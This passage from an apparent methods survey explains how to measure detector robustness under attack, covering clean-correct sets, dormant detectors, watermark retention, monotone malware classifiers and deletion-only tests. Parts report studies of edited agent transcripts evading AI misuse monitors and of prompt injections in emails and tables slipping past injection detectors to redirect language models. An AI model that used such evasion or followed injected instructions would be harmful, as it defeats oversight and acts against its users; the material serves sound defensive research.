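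Awad and colleagues don't give the minimum recall a detector needed to stay in the study, and they report no false positive rates. All of their test images are synthetic, so a program that called every image synthetic would have had a recall of 100% and stayed in the study.

Dormancy also depends on the test conditions. GramNet caught 93.5% of the unedited images but only 0.48% after JPEG compression at quality 75, which people often use without meaning to fool anyone. Awad and colleagues applied the same compression to images redrawn by their attack, a neural network called Tricker.

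| Detector | Recall, compressed only | Recall, attacked and then compressed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GramNet | 0.48% | 0.11% | 0.4 points |
| RINE | 72.87% | 50.40% | 22.5 points |
| D³ | 63.18% | 40.22% | 23.0 points |
| SPAI | 83.75% | 37.89% | 45.9 points |

GramNet is a real example of detector C. It has by far the smallest loss, but only because compression had already stopped it from firing. Comparing the attacked images with the original, uncompressed ones leads to the opposite mistake. GramNet's recall then falls by more than 93 points, and the attack appears responsible for the drop even though compression caused nearly all of it. Awad and colleagues warn against this interpretation. A tester should repeat the dormancy check in every condition where the attack is run, and in this case leave GramNet out of the comparison on compressed images.

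### Measures that give no credit for silence

A weak detector can do well on some measures of robustness much more easily than on others. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues replaced parts of each machine text with human writing. When they replaced 20% of the text at random positions, Binoculars fell 33.2 points, from 92.0% to 58.8%, while the entropy detector fell 2.1 points, from 23.4% to 21.3%.

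Dividing each loss by the detector's starting rate doesn't change the order, since Binoculars lost 36% of its true positive rate and the entropy detector lost 9%. Yet after the edits, Binoculars still caught nearly three times as many machine texts as the entropy detector. The entropy detector's rate is stable partly because some of its hits are close to random and so depend little on what the text says.

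Li and colleagues avoid this problem by summarising robustness with an absolute area:

R = (1 ÷ 0.5) × ∫ TPR(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 0.5,

where r is the fraction of the text that they replaced and TPR(r) is the true positive rate at that fraction. R is simply the average true positive rate as replacement rises from none of the text to half of it. They estimate it from seven measured points and report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

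R is not adjusted for a low starting rate, so a detector gets credit only for the texts it catches. On the news articles continued by Granite, the entropy detector's detection rate starts at 8.0%. If that rate stayed the same however much of the text changed, the detector would be perfectly robust by a measure based on the drop from the clean run, but its R would be 8. Binoculars starts at 97.2% on the same articles, and its R would be 48.6 even if its rate fell in a straight line to zero.

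An absolute area can't show by itself how much damage the edits did, because a strong detector whose performance falls steeply can have the same area as a mediocre one that hardly changes. A program that flags everything also gets the maximum area, so the measure is only useful at a fixed false positive rate. It is safest to report the true positive rates before and after the attack side by side.

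In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) includes the clean run in the definition of failure for image classifiers that can either label an image or reject it as suspicious. The trivial defence here, the opposite of C, rejects every image, so no attack can make it give a wrong label.

Let f be the classifier, x an unedited image and y its correct label. The classifier fails on x if

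f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) equal to neither y nor "reject".

The robust risk with detection is the expected share of images on which the classifier fails. Rejecting an edited image is acceptable, but rejecting an unedited one counts as a failure, so the defence that rejects everything has a risk of 100%. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 unedited images correctly, mislabels six and rejects four, and an attack makes it mislabel 20 of the 90, its risk is 30%.

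The paper's main proof also depends on the requirement to get unedited images right. Tramèr shows how to turn a classifier that can reject images and is robust up to distance ε into one that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. When the original classifier rejects an edited image, the new one searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the original accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the unedited image is within range and the original classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε of the unedited image, so its label must be right. If a defence could reject everything and still count as robust, the search would find nothing and the proof would fail. The search would take far too long in practice, but Tramèr intends the proof as a check on whether a claimed result is plausible.

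Few papers report this risk, so Tramèr estimates an upper limit from the figures they do give:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + false negative rate + error on unedited images.

The false positive rate is the share of unedited images that the defence rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of attacked images that get past it. For one published defence, the three terms were 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to a claimed risk of at most 44%. The defence that rejects everything has a false negative rate of zero but a false positive rate of 100%, so rejecting everything brings no benefit. Some papers reported only an area under the curve, and Tramèr couldn't use it to derive a useful limit on the risk.

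The definition needs one change to suit ordinary detectors. In his setting, rejecting an unedited image is always wrong, but a spam filter is right not to flag ordinary mail. On a test set with 10 positives and 990 negatives, detector C would fail on only the 10 positives, for a risk of 1%. The tester should therefore calculate the risk separately for each class, which puts C's risk on the positives at 100%. The share of the 200 essays that each detector catches both before and after the attack is 40% for A, 0.5% for B and 0% for C, and an operator would rank them in the same order.

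### What to do with the detectors that fail the check

Leaving weak detectors out of a study can make the field look better than it is. Someone who saw only the four detectors that Awad and colleagues attacked might conclude that such tools usually catch 90% of synthetic images, when several others missed too many to be worth attacking. A detector that already misses most fakes is the easiest to beat. Researchers can also use exclusion to remove inconvenient results, especially if they choose the cut-off afterwards.

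These are good reasons to report the weak detectors, but not to include them in the averages. On the compressed images, average recall over all four detectors fell from 55.1% to 32.2% under attack, a loss of 22.9 points. Without GramNet, the dormant detector, it fell from 73.3% to 42.8%, a loss of 30.4 points. Including GramNet makes the attack look about a quarter weaker than it was against the three working detectors.

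A better solution is to list every detector with its true positive rate, its false positive rate and their intervals, and to label those below the minimum as dormant. Attack success rates for dormant detectors should be left blank, not reported as 0%, and averages should cover only the remaining detectors, with their number stated. Awad and colleagues do part of this by publishing the unattacked recall of the SIDBench detectors, including those they dropped. If an attacker can make a dormant rule fire, as with the SQL injection rule, that result should be reported in a separate column.

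Tests of defences need the same control. Li and colleagues tested whether detectors hold up better when no single word can have an extreme effect on the total score. When they replaced text at random positions, this limit raised the rank detector's absolute area by 42.8 points on short stories continued by Qwen, and by 0.0 on SQuAD paragraphs continued by the same model. The second result isn't evidence against the defence, because the rank detector couldn't tell machine text from human text on those paragraphs even before the edits.

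## Why attacks are restricted to instances the detector already gets right

A detector that passes the dormancy check still makes mistakes. If a spam filter misses a scam email both before and after an attacker rewords it, a tester who counts every scam that reaches the inbox will wrongly count that miss as a success for the attack. Restricting the attack to instances the detector classifies correctly before any edit (the clean-correct set), as Fujiyama and Shamim did, prevents this.

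### Splitting accuracy under attack into its parts

Let c be the detector's clean accuracy, s the attack success rate on the clean-correct set, and r the share of clean errors that the edit happens to correct. Out of n instances, the detector gets cn right before the attack. The attack flips a share s of those, which leaves c(1 − s)n. The detector got the other (1 − c)n wrong, and the edit accidentally corrects a share r of them, which adds (1 − c)rn. Dividing by n gives

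accuracy under attack = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)r.

If the tester attacks only positives, c is the true positive rate and the formula gives the true positive rate under attack.

Two detectors can reach the same accuracy under attack in very different ways. For example, detectors D and E are each tested on 100 instances, with r = 0.

| | Detector D | Detector E |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, c | 0.90 | 0.60 |
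| Attack success on the clean-correct set, s | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Right before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Flipped by the attack | 36 | 6 |
| Right after the attack | 54 | 54 |

Both detectors have an accuracy of 0.54 under attack, although E resists the attack far better. If every wrong verdict counted as a successful attack, both would have an attack success rate of 46%, but E already made 40 of its 46 errors before the attack.

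Reporting only s would also be misleading, because it makes E look better than D. If attackers edit a share a of the inputs, accuracy is c(1 − as). When they edit one input in ten, D gets 86.4% right and E gets 59.4%. E matches D only when attackers edit every input. Readers therefore need both numbers, because c measures how often the detector is correct without an attack and s measures how often attacks overturn those correct verdicts.

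Accuracy falls by cs − (1 − c)r, so the wrong verdicts that the attack accidentally corrects, (1 − c)r, offset some of the right verdicts it overturns. If c is 0.5 and both s and r are 0.3, the attack overturns 30% of the right verdicts, but accuracy doesn't change. In Chen and colleagues' test of security agents, new successes offset most of the losses.

### The worst-case convention for image classifiers

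The correction term disappears if the attacker can leave an input unedited, because an attacker who wants a wrong verdict has no reason to edit an input that already gets one. A test that looks for the worst edit within a budget therefore counts every clean error as an error under attack, and accuracy under attack is c(1 − s).

Image classifier evaluations usually attack only the images that the classifier already labels correctly. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. The AutoAttack code first runs the classifier on the clean images, then attacks only those labeled correctly. Each later attack gets only the images that the classifier still labeled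 correctly under the earlier ones.

Taking the worst result for each image matters because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and each of two attacks flips 20 of the 90. If only five images are flipped by both, the two attacks together flip 35. The combined attack success rate is then 35 out of 90, or 39%, compared with 22% for each attack alone.

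RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It ranks models by accuracy under attack, so D and E would tie, but it also lists clean accuracy. With r = 0, a reader can work out the missing number:

s = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy).

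For D this is 1 − 0.54/0.90 = 0.40, and for E it is 1 − 0.54/0.60 = 0.10.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and reports running it on 1,024 images at several budgets. A curve of accuracy against budget contains both c and s if it starts at a budget of zero, where no edit is possible and accuracy under attack therefore equals c.

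The convention suits an attacker who knows which inputs the detector already gets wrong. A spammer who rewords every message doesn't know this and may turn some misses into hits. Edits that aren't aimed at a detector, such as image compression, may do the same. In those cases the tester should measure r rather than assume it is zero.

### A watermark test that reports clean rate, edited rate and retention

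Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) report the clean rate and the attacked rate separately in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*. To watermark an image, their software generates N candidates for the same prompt, reduces the content of each to an M-bit code, and chooses which one to return using a secret key that favours some codes over others. The detector recomputes an image's code and fires if the key gives that code a high enough score. An edit that preserves the image's content should mostly preserve its code.

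In one test, Yossef and colleagues had an image-editing model alter 80 watermarked images, for example by removing background clutter or changing the camera angle. They fixed the detector's threshold before editing. They report the detection rates before and after the edit, as well as retention (1 − s), the share of initially detected images that the detector still catches afterwards.

At a false positive rate of 20%, the version with 32 candidates and 12 bits caught 88.8% of the images before editing and 66.2% after. Its retention was 74.6%. Since 0.888 × 0.746 = 0.662, it had already caught every image it detected after editing, so r was zero. The version with 16 candidates and 8 bits had a higher retention, 84.8%, and also caught more of the edited images, 70.0%. Longer codes make unedited images easier to detect, but they also have more bits that an edit can change.

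At a false positive rate of 5%, the ranking of the methods depends heavily on which number is used. The last three rows show competing watermarks that change how the model generates the image.

| Watermark | Detected before editing | Detected after editing | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 candidates, 4 bits | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100.0% |
| 16 candidates, 8 bits | 31.2% | 27.5% | 84.0% |
| 32 candidates, 12 bits | 55.0% | 37.5% | 68.2% |
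| Tree-Ring | 100.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| SEAL | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The version with 8 candidates retained all its detections, but it had detected only 10 images before the attack. Tree-Ring lost 70% of its detections and still detected 24 images after it. Because 10 images is such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-candidate version's retention also extends down to about 69%.

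The low clean rates are partly unavoidable. Yossef and colleagues prove that a watermark which only chooses among N finished images can't have a true positive rate above N times its false positive rate. With 8 candidates and a false positive rate of 5%, the ceiling is 40%. Retention makes their method look better because it leaves out this limitation, but they report the detection rates next to it.

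The row for 16 candidates is a real case where r isn't zero. Its percentages correspond to 25 images detected before editing and 22 after. Retention of 84.0% means 21 of the 25 survived, so one of the 22 must be an image the detector missed before editing. The formula gives 0.3125 × 0.84 + 0.6875 × (1/55) = 0.275, as in the table. Using only the two detection rates would give an estimated attack success rate of 1 − 22/25 = 12%, but the actual rate is 16%.

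Even if an edit erased the watermark completely, retention would stay above zero, because the detector would still fire on some edited images by chance, at about its false positive rate. At the 20% setting, SEAL retained 10.0% of its detections, while its detector fired on 19.5% of edited images that had never carried a watermark, so the retained detections are no evidence that any of SEAL's signal survived. The version with 32 candidates retained 74.6% against a false positive rate of 20.5%, which is clearly more than chance.

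### Own pools and a common pool

When a tester attacks each detector only on its own clean-correct instances, different detectors are tested on different instances. A detector that catches only the obvious cases may then get an easier test than one that also catches difficult ones.

Suppose 60 of 100 scam emails are crude and 40 are well written. A narrow filter catches only the crude ones, and a broad filter catches them all. An attack makes a filter miss 10% of the crude emails it previously caught and 60% of the well-written ones.

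| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 60 | 100 |
| Flipped by the attack | 6 | 6 + 24 = 30 |
| Attack success, own pool | 10% | 30% |
| Attack success, common pool of 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Caught after the attack | 54 | 70 |

The broad filter looks three times as vulnerable as the narrow one when each is tested on its own pool, the emails it catches without an attack. The whole difference comes from emails that the narrow filter misses with or without an attack. The two filters are equally resistant on the common pool, the 60 emails that both catch. The broad filter is at least as good in every respect that matters to a user, so someone who saw only the own-pool comparison could buy the wrong product.

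The same caution applies to the six versions of the scanner rule that Fujiyama and Shamim attacked. Each version had its own pool of between 34 and 161 cases.

A common pool solves this problem, but it can be small. If detector i has clean accuracy cᵢ, the share of instances that all the detectors get right is at least 1 − Σ(1 − cᵢ) and at most the lowest cᵢ. For eight detectors with 90% clean accuracy each, the common pool could contain between 20% and 90% of the instances, or 43% (0.9⁸) if their errors were independent. In the scanner study, the common pool for the rule and its eight judges still contained 147 of the 161 cases.

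A common pool also loses the difficult instances, because it contains only those the weakest detector gets right. Detectors often differ most on these difficult instances. In the example above, the common pool contains no well-written scams, so a tester who looked only at that pool would not learn that the attack defeats 60% of them. Adding one poor detector can shrink the pool and change every other detector's score, so anyone who reports a result on a common pool should name the detectors that define it.

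Sometimes no common pool exists. In the watermark study, each method produces its own images, so the detectors have no shared set of watermarked images to read. The closest substitute would be to match the images by prompt.

These comparisons answer different questions, so a careful tester will report more than one. Results on a detector's own pool show how far to trust its correct verdicts under attack. Results on a common pool show which of several detectors resists better on the same material. The rate on the full set after the attack, 54 against 70 in the example, is the most useful number for choosing a detector, and it doesn't require a pool.

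### Verdicts that were right by luck

The discussion so far assumes that a detector always gives the same verdict for the same input. Language models often don't, because their answers can involve random sampling, so an instance may enter the clean-correct set only because of a lucky run.

Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of giving the right verdict each time it runs, whatever the instance. A tester runs it once on 100 instances and keeps the 90 or so that it gets right. If the tester runs it again on those 90 without editing them, about nine verdicts will flip. A tester who had made an edit that had no effect between the two runs would therefore report an attack success rate of about 10%.

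The judge's overall accuracy doesn't change, because about nine of the ten instances it got wrong are now right. In the formula, s is 0.1 and r is 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A tester who compared accuracy before and after would correctly find no effect. The false effect appears only after the tester discards the clean errors.

The remedy is to run the selected instances again without edits and report how many flip. Call that share u. If the attack reliably flips a share s of the instances and leaves the others as noisy as before, the tester will observe a flip rate of s + (1 − s)u. Solving for s gives

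s = (observed flip rate − u) ÷ (1 − u).

With an observed rate of 28% and u = 10%, the attack itself accounts for 0.18/0.90 = 20%.

A stricter selection doesn't replace the rerun. If the judge has a 10% chance of error on every instance, 10% of the instances it gets right three times in a row will still flip on the fourth run. Requiring three correct runs helps if the judge consistently gets some instances right and guesses on others, because it removes most of the instances the judge guesses on, but it also leaves an easier set.

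Fujiyama and Shamim measured this noise by running seven judges on the same 34 cases ten times each. The judges' self-agreement ranged from 94% to 100%. Noise on that scale can't explain the steep rise in forged verdicts among the weakest judges, but it could easily explain a one-point rise like DeepSeek-Coder-V2's.

If the detector is a panel of judges, the rerun has to use the same panel. Repeating the full panel changed 0.3% of verdicts, but changing which judges sat on a panel of three changed 4.5% on identical evidence.

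Repeated attempts make noise a bigger problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors, language models that read transcripts of an AI agent's work and score how suspicious it looks. The benchmark covers two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. In the other, prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in an email or web page as if its user had written them.

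In an exploratory test of evasion, Pramod and colleagues edited only the first 40 harmful transcripts of each kind that the monitor flagged, so each result is a count out of 40. They allowed up to five attempts per transcript and counted an evasion only if the monitor missed the edited transcript in at least two of three runs.

The majority vote greatly reduces noise, but allowing five attempts reintroduces some of it. If a monitor had a 90% chance of flagging an unedited transcript on each run, the majority of three runs would miss it with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.972⁵, or about 13%, so roughly 5 transcripts out of 40 would be missed at least once even if the attack had no effect.

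The highest count in the study is also 5 out of 40. The description of the test doesn't mention a rerun of the unedited transcripts, so noise could explain this count. But noise should produce evasions in all five rounds, and none came after the second, which is some evidence against it. The monitors may also be much steadier than 90%, since the benchmark's scores for locally run models are averages of five samples.

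A detector that flags nearly everything can also be right by luck, even if its verdicts are perfectly consistent. One monitor in the benchmark reads the whole conversation and judges the intent behind it. With Gemma 4, a Google model, as the judge, it gave 63% of the harmless transcripts in the injection set the maximum suspicion score of 10. The evasion test used a threshold of 5 for this monitor, so the Gemma version would flag at least those 63%. Most of its 40 "caught" injections could then be transcripts that it would have flagged whatever the agent had done. Selecting only correctly flagged injections can't reveal this because they are all harmful, so the tester also needs the false positive rate.

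### The misses that the restriction leaves out

An attacker doesn't need to edit an input that the detector already misses. Excluding those inputs from the denominator is the right way to measure resistance to edits, but the resulting score doesn't count the easiest way past the detector.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how much damage such misses can do. He tested three detectors that screen text for prompt injection before an application's language model reads it. He fixed each detector's threshold at a level that flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts. The test included 210 injections hidden in emails and tables. To find out which injections worked, he gave the same emails and tables to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, with no other defence. The injections succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one.

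In this table, each pair of percentages gives the result for the larger model and then the smaller one.

| Detector | Missed, of 210 | Success rate of missed attacks | Success rate of caught attacks | Share of working attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 143 | 38% / 43% | 46% / 43% | 64% / 68% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 117 | 44% / 41% | 37% / 45% | 60% / 53% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 199 | 42% / 44% | 27% / 18% | 97% / 98% |

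Biswas found no sign that detectors miss mainly weak attacks that would have failed anyway. For ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2, missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones. The confidence intervals overlap in every row, but they are wide enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction. For the smallest detector they are hardly informative, because it caught only 11 attacks.

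Suppose an evasion attack succeeded on 10% of ProtectAI-v2's clean hits, which would be a respectable result. The detector has only 67 hits, so the attack would add about 7 misses to the existing 143. The detector would then miss about 150 of the 210 injections, but the reported 10% would reflect only the 7 misses caused by the attack.

ProtectAI-v2's correct detections are also suspect, because it flagged 32% of the injections but 40% of the harmless documents from the same source. It would have done slightly better by flagging documents at random, which may be why the attacks it caught were no more dangerous than those it missed.

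Biswas puts most weight on a different finding, that the detectors were nearly certain when they were wrong. On average, they gave the attacks they missed at least a 99% probability of being harmless. This is less surprising given his thresholds, which lie between 0.004 and 0.028. A detector misses an attack only if it puts the probability of an attack below the threshold, so every miss has a confidence above 97% by definition. In practice, though, catching the missed attacks would require lowering the thresholds even further, and ProtectAI-v2 already raises too many false alarms on documents.

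The targets were small models with no defence of their own, and a language model judged some of the successes, so the figure of roughly 40% might not hold for a current commercial system. The number of misses doesn't depend on the target model.

Biswas's misses at least show up in the clean run, where a reader would notice a low c. Misses on kinds of attack that the test set doesn't contain don't show up there. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, studied these misses in network intrusion detectors, which classify records of network traffic as harmless or malicious. He trained four models on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset, and set each to a false positive rate of 1%.

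Zaro first tested the models on the kinds of attack in their training data. He altered features that an attacker could control, such as packet sizes and timing, and recorded the lowest detection rate under any of his methods at moderate budgets. He then retrained each model with one family of attacks left out at a time and measured how much of that family it detected.

| Model | Known attacks, unedited | Known attacks, worst case | Unseen families, average |
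|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, does well on both numbers that this section recommends. Its clean detection rate is 99.9%, so the clean-correct set is nearly the whole test set, and the attack success rate is only about 5%. Yet it missed more than three quarters of the traffic from unseen families, even though nobody had edited that traffic to evade it.

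Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks in place of new ones. The held-out families were meant to test that method, and it failed. An altered attack stays close to the original in the features the model uses, whereas a new family may look completely different. All four models detected every unseen flooding attack launched from many machines at once, probably because their training data still contained similar attacks from single machines. When the single-machine attacks were held out instead, the FT-Transformer caught only 3.8% of them.

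The 22.8% average counts six families equally, although two are very small. Weighting the families by traffic volume raises it to 37.1%, still far below 94.6%. Detection also varies between training runs. The FT-Transformer detected 88.2% of an unseen family of botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four. The clean-correct set for new attacks can therefore depend on which records were in the training sample.

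The comparison has two limits. Retraining without an attack family produces a different model from the one that faced the altered attacks, and the random split put traffic from the same session in both the training and test data, which makes known attacks easier to detect. When Zaro split the data by time for three of the models, the gaps stayed between 29 and 62 points. On a second dataset, they ranged from 16.5 to 67.9 points.

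The difference can matter when choosing a model. Random forest and XGBoost both score 99.7% on altered attacks and have clean detection rates of 100.0%, so c and s are no basis for choosing between them. On unseen families, random forest detected nearly twice as much as XGBoost.

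## How deletion-only edits separate lost evidence from forged evidence

Counting flips on clean-correct instances measures how many correct verdicts an edit overturned, but not which part of the edit overturned them. Suppose a server refuses a request with the reply "Access denied. Ticket 4471." An attacker replaces the first sentence with "Password on file.", and a scanner that had reported nothing now reports a leak. The new sentence may have fooled the scanner, or removing the refusal may have been enough, since a scanner that treats every reply without a refusal as a leak would also report one for "Ticket 4471." alone.

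The two faults need different repairs. A scanner fooled by the forged sentence should take its evidence from somewhere the attacker can't write. A scanner that fires when the refusal is missing will raise a false alarm even without an attacker, whenever a connection drops halfway through a reply.

### Four versions of each input

An edit that overwrites something both deletes and adds content. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) leaves replacement out of its list of robustness properties for this reason. A tester can separate the effects of the deletion and the addition by running the detector on four versions of each instance.

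| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Access denied. Ticket 4471. |
| Deleted | Ticket 4471. |
| Added to | Access denied. Password on file. Ticket 4471. |
| Overwritten | Password on file. Ticket 4471. |

All versions use the same edit position, added text and threshold, so they differ only in what the edit removed or added. The next table gives invented results for 100 negative instances on which a detector did not fire in the clean run.

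| Fires after deletion? | Fires after addition? | Fires after overwriting? | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 53 |
| no | yes | yes | 22 |
| yes | no | yes | 10 |
| no | no | yes | 8 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 3 |

Deletion flips 17 verdicts, addition 26 and overwriting 44. The added text was necessary for 30 of the 44 overwriting flips (22 + 8), because deletion alone would not have produced them. It was sufficient for 26 (22 + 4), because it also flips those verdicts with the original text still in place. Subtracting 17 from 44 gives 27 rather than 30 because the 17 deletion flips include three instances, shown in the last row, where deletion triggers the detector but the added text stops it from firing.

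A standard check for interaction also fails here. If the two halves of the edit worked independently, the flips from overwriting should roughly equal the flips from deletion plus those from addition, and 44 is close to 17 + 26 = 43. But the halves interact in 15 of the 100 instances. Eight needed both halves, four would have flipped with either half, and in three the halves worked against each other. These effects mostly cancel in the totals, leaving a difference of only one (8 − 4 − 3).

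Even a simple detector can produce this kind of interaction. Suppose a detector fires when its score exceeds 10. An input scores 8, deleting a sentence raises the score by 1.5, and adding another sentence raises it by another 1.5. The two effects on the score add up, but the verdict flips only when the attacker makes both edits. If a detector outputs scores, the tester should therefore compare scores as well as verdicts across the four versions. If it outputs only verdicts, the full table of paired results is the most informative thing to publish.

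The pairing also gives a sharper test of whether the added text mattered. Overwriting and deletion disagree on 33 instances, 30 of which flip only under overwriting and three only under deletion. If the added text made no difference overall, each of the 33 would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided in favour of overwriting would be less than one in a million. (This is McNemar's test.)

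### Detectors that deletion can't set off

For some detectors the result of the deletion arm is known before anyone runs it. Treat an input as a set S of pieces of evidence, with a score f(S), and let the detector fire when f(S) is above a threshold t. The detector is monotone if more evidence never lowers its score:

if S is contained in S′, then f(S) ≤ f(S′).

If the detector is silent on a negative instance S, then f(S) ≤ t. Deleting anything from S leaves a subset D, so f(D) ≤ f(S) ≤ t and the detector stays silent.

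A deletion-only test for false confirmation can't produce any flips against a monotone detector. The zero result is still worth reporting, because it means any flips under overwriting needed the added text. But the tester could have derived that result from the source code, and running the test on more instances adds no information.

The scanner study includes a rule that searches a reply for sensitive words. Cutting off the end of a reply can't add a word that wasn't already there, so the rule's zero flips in 161 cases followed from how it works.

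That argument depends on what counts as a deletion. Removing characters from the middle of a text can join the remaining pieces into a new string that triggers the detector. For example, the word-searching rule looks for "otp", short for one-time password, and deleting the space in "hot pie" produces "hotpie", which contains it. A tester who wants a pure deletion arm should remove whole words or fields, or cut only from the end, and check that the cut hasn't created a new match.

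### The same inequality in malware detection

Malware research has used monotone detectors for years, for the opposite purpose. Attackers often pad malicious programs with harmless content so that benign features outnumber malicious ones. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a classifier whose score can't fall when an attacker adds features. Trained and tested on more than a million programs, it detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The guarantee lowered the detection rate by about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier. Microsoft points out that attackers have to remove malicious features to evade such a model. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of what a program does while it runs, so a new line in the log can't make the program look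 less suspicious.

Resisting padding is the same property as staying silent under deletion. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call a detector robust if, whenever it fires on a program P, it also fires on every program P′ the attacker can make from P. If the attacker can only add things, a robust detector that is silent on P′ must also be silent on every version of P′ with some of the additions removed. This version of the argument needs only the detector's verdicts, not its scores.

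A deletion that causes a false alarm also shows that an attacker might evade the classifier by adding what was deleted. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points for one feature, subtracts 2 for another and flags any program that scores above 2. A harmless program with both features scores 1 and is not flagged. Deleting the second feature raises the score to 3 and causes a false alarm. An attacker could therefore hide a malicious program that has only the first feature by adding the second. A tester who finds flips under deletion should try adding the deleted features to real positives.

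The guarantee must cover harmless files as well as malicious ones, though. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* contrasts full monotonicity, which applies to both, with a weaker property that only prevents malicious files from evading detection through unrestricted insertion. Under the weaker property, deleting content from a harmless file could still trigger the detector.

Monotonicity can reduce a detector's accuracy because no feature can count as evidence that a program is harmless. If malware differed from ordinary software only by lacking some reassuring feature, a monotone detector couldn't separate them. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to limit this loss by changing how a detector for Android apps combines its evidence. Many detectors effectively give each feature a list of numbers and add the lists together, so a negative number can cancel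 a positive one. Their detector, MalSets, keeps only the largest value in each position and gives every position a non-negative weight. Adding a feature can't lower any of these values, so it can't lower the score. They report that MalSets matched the state of the art on unedited apps and that none of five kinds of attack evaded it. The second result follows from the design, because all five attacks only add content.

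### Detectors for which the deletion arm is informative

Deletion can trigger any detector that responds to something missing. For example, Gimenez and colleagues count the removal of a program's digital signature as a warning sign, so stripping the signature from a harmless program raises its suspicion score. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) lets a designer require that the score fall as certain features increase, so deleting those features raises the score.

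Proportions and averages behave the same way. If 10 of a file's 100 text strings look suspicious, the suspicious share is 10%. Deleting 50 of the others doubles the share to 20% without adding anything suspicious. Deletion can also mislead detectors of machine-written text that average a score over all the words, because removing the least predictable words makes the remaining text look more predictable. A similar effect may explain why RADAR flagged most of the shortened human passages in Shill and Nandi's tests, even though the edits added no words.

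Deletion can also forge evidence by changing the structure of the text. One check in the scanner's dormant SQL injection rule requires two replies to differ, and truncating one of them meets that condition. The refined credential rule in the same study ignores strings in common identifier formats, but a cut that breaks the format could in principle make the rule fire. Its zero flips under deletion are therefore evidence of robustness to deletion, though from only 55 cases.

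Nothing guarantees which way a deletion will move a language-model judge's verdict. The judge may read a reply that breaks off mid-sentence as a sign of a server error, or it may no longer see a refusal that would have lowered its suspicion. Fujiyama and Shamim's study lacks deletion counts, which would therefore have been most informative for these judges.

### How much a count of zero rules out

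When a detector isn't monotone, the strength of a null result depends on the number of cases. If deletion flips a share p of instances, the chance of seeing no flips among n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With zero flips out of 161, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The upper bound is 5.3% for the refined credential rule's 55 cases and 17% for the scanner study's held-out rules, which had zero flips out of 16. These bounds are one-sided. Detector C's 0 out of 200 gave 1.8% earlier because that interval was two-sided, which makes it wider. A tester needs 299 cases without a flip to get the bound below 1%.

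These bounds assume that the cases are independent. If the 161 replies were so similar that they were only as informative as 20 independent ones, the bound would be 14%.

Deletion-only results cover only the deletions that the tester tried. An addition attack counts as successful if any allowed addition works, which can mean hundreds of attempts per instance, while the deletion arm may consist of a few truncations. A 100-word reply contains 5,050 unbroken runs of words that the tester could delete. Searching the additions more thoroughly than the deletions biases the comparison towards the conclusion that the added content made the attack succeed. A fair comparison gives both arms the same number of attempts and the same freedom to adapt to the detector.

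### Deletion as an evasion attack

In an evasion test, the tester should expect deletion to succeed. A detector that responds to evidence should stop firing when that evidence is removed, and one that keeps firing may be responding to something else. Addition isolates the effect of forged content here, because it leaves all the original evidence in place. Herzog and colleagues describe a case in which Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDF files and lowered a detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%, a drop that lost evidence can't explain.

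Deletion may also change the correct label. If the part of a malicious program that steals passwords is deleted, the rest may be harmless, and a detector would be right not to flag it. Researchers commonly restrict attacks on malware detectors to additions to avoid breaking the malware, and Herzog and colleagues treat removal as out of scope. A tester who does use deletion has to relabel every edited instance.

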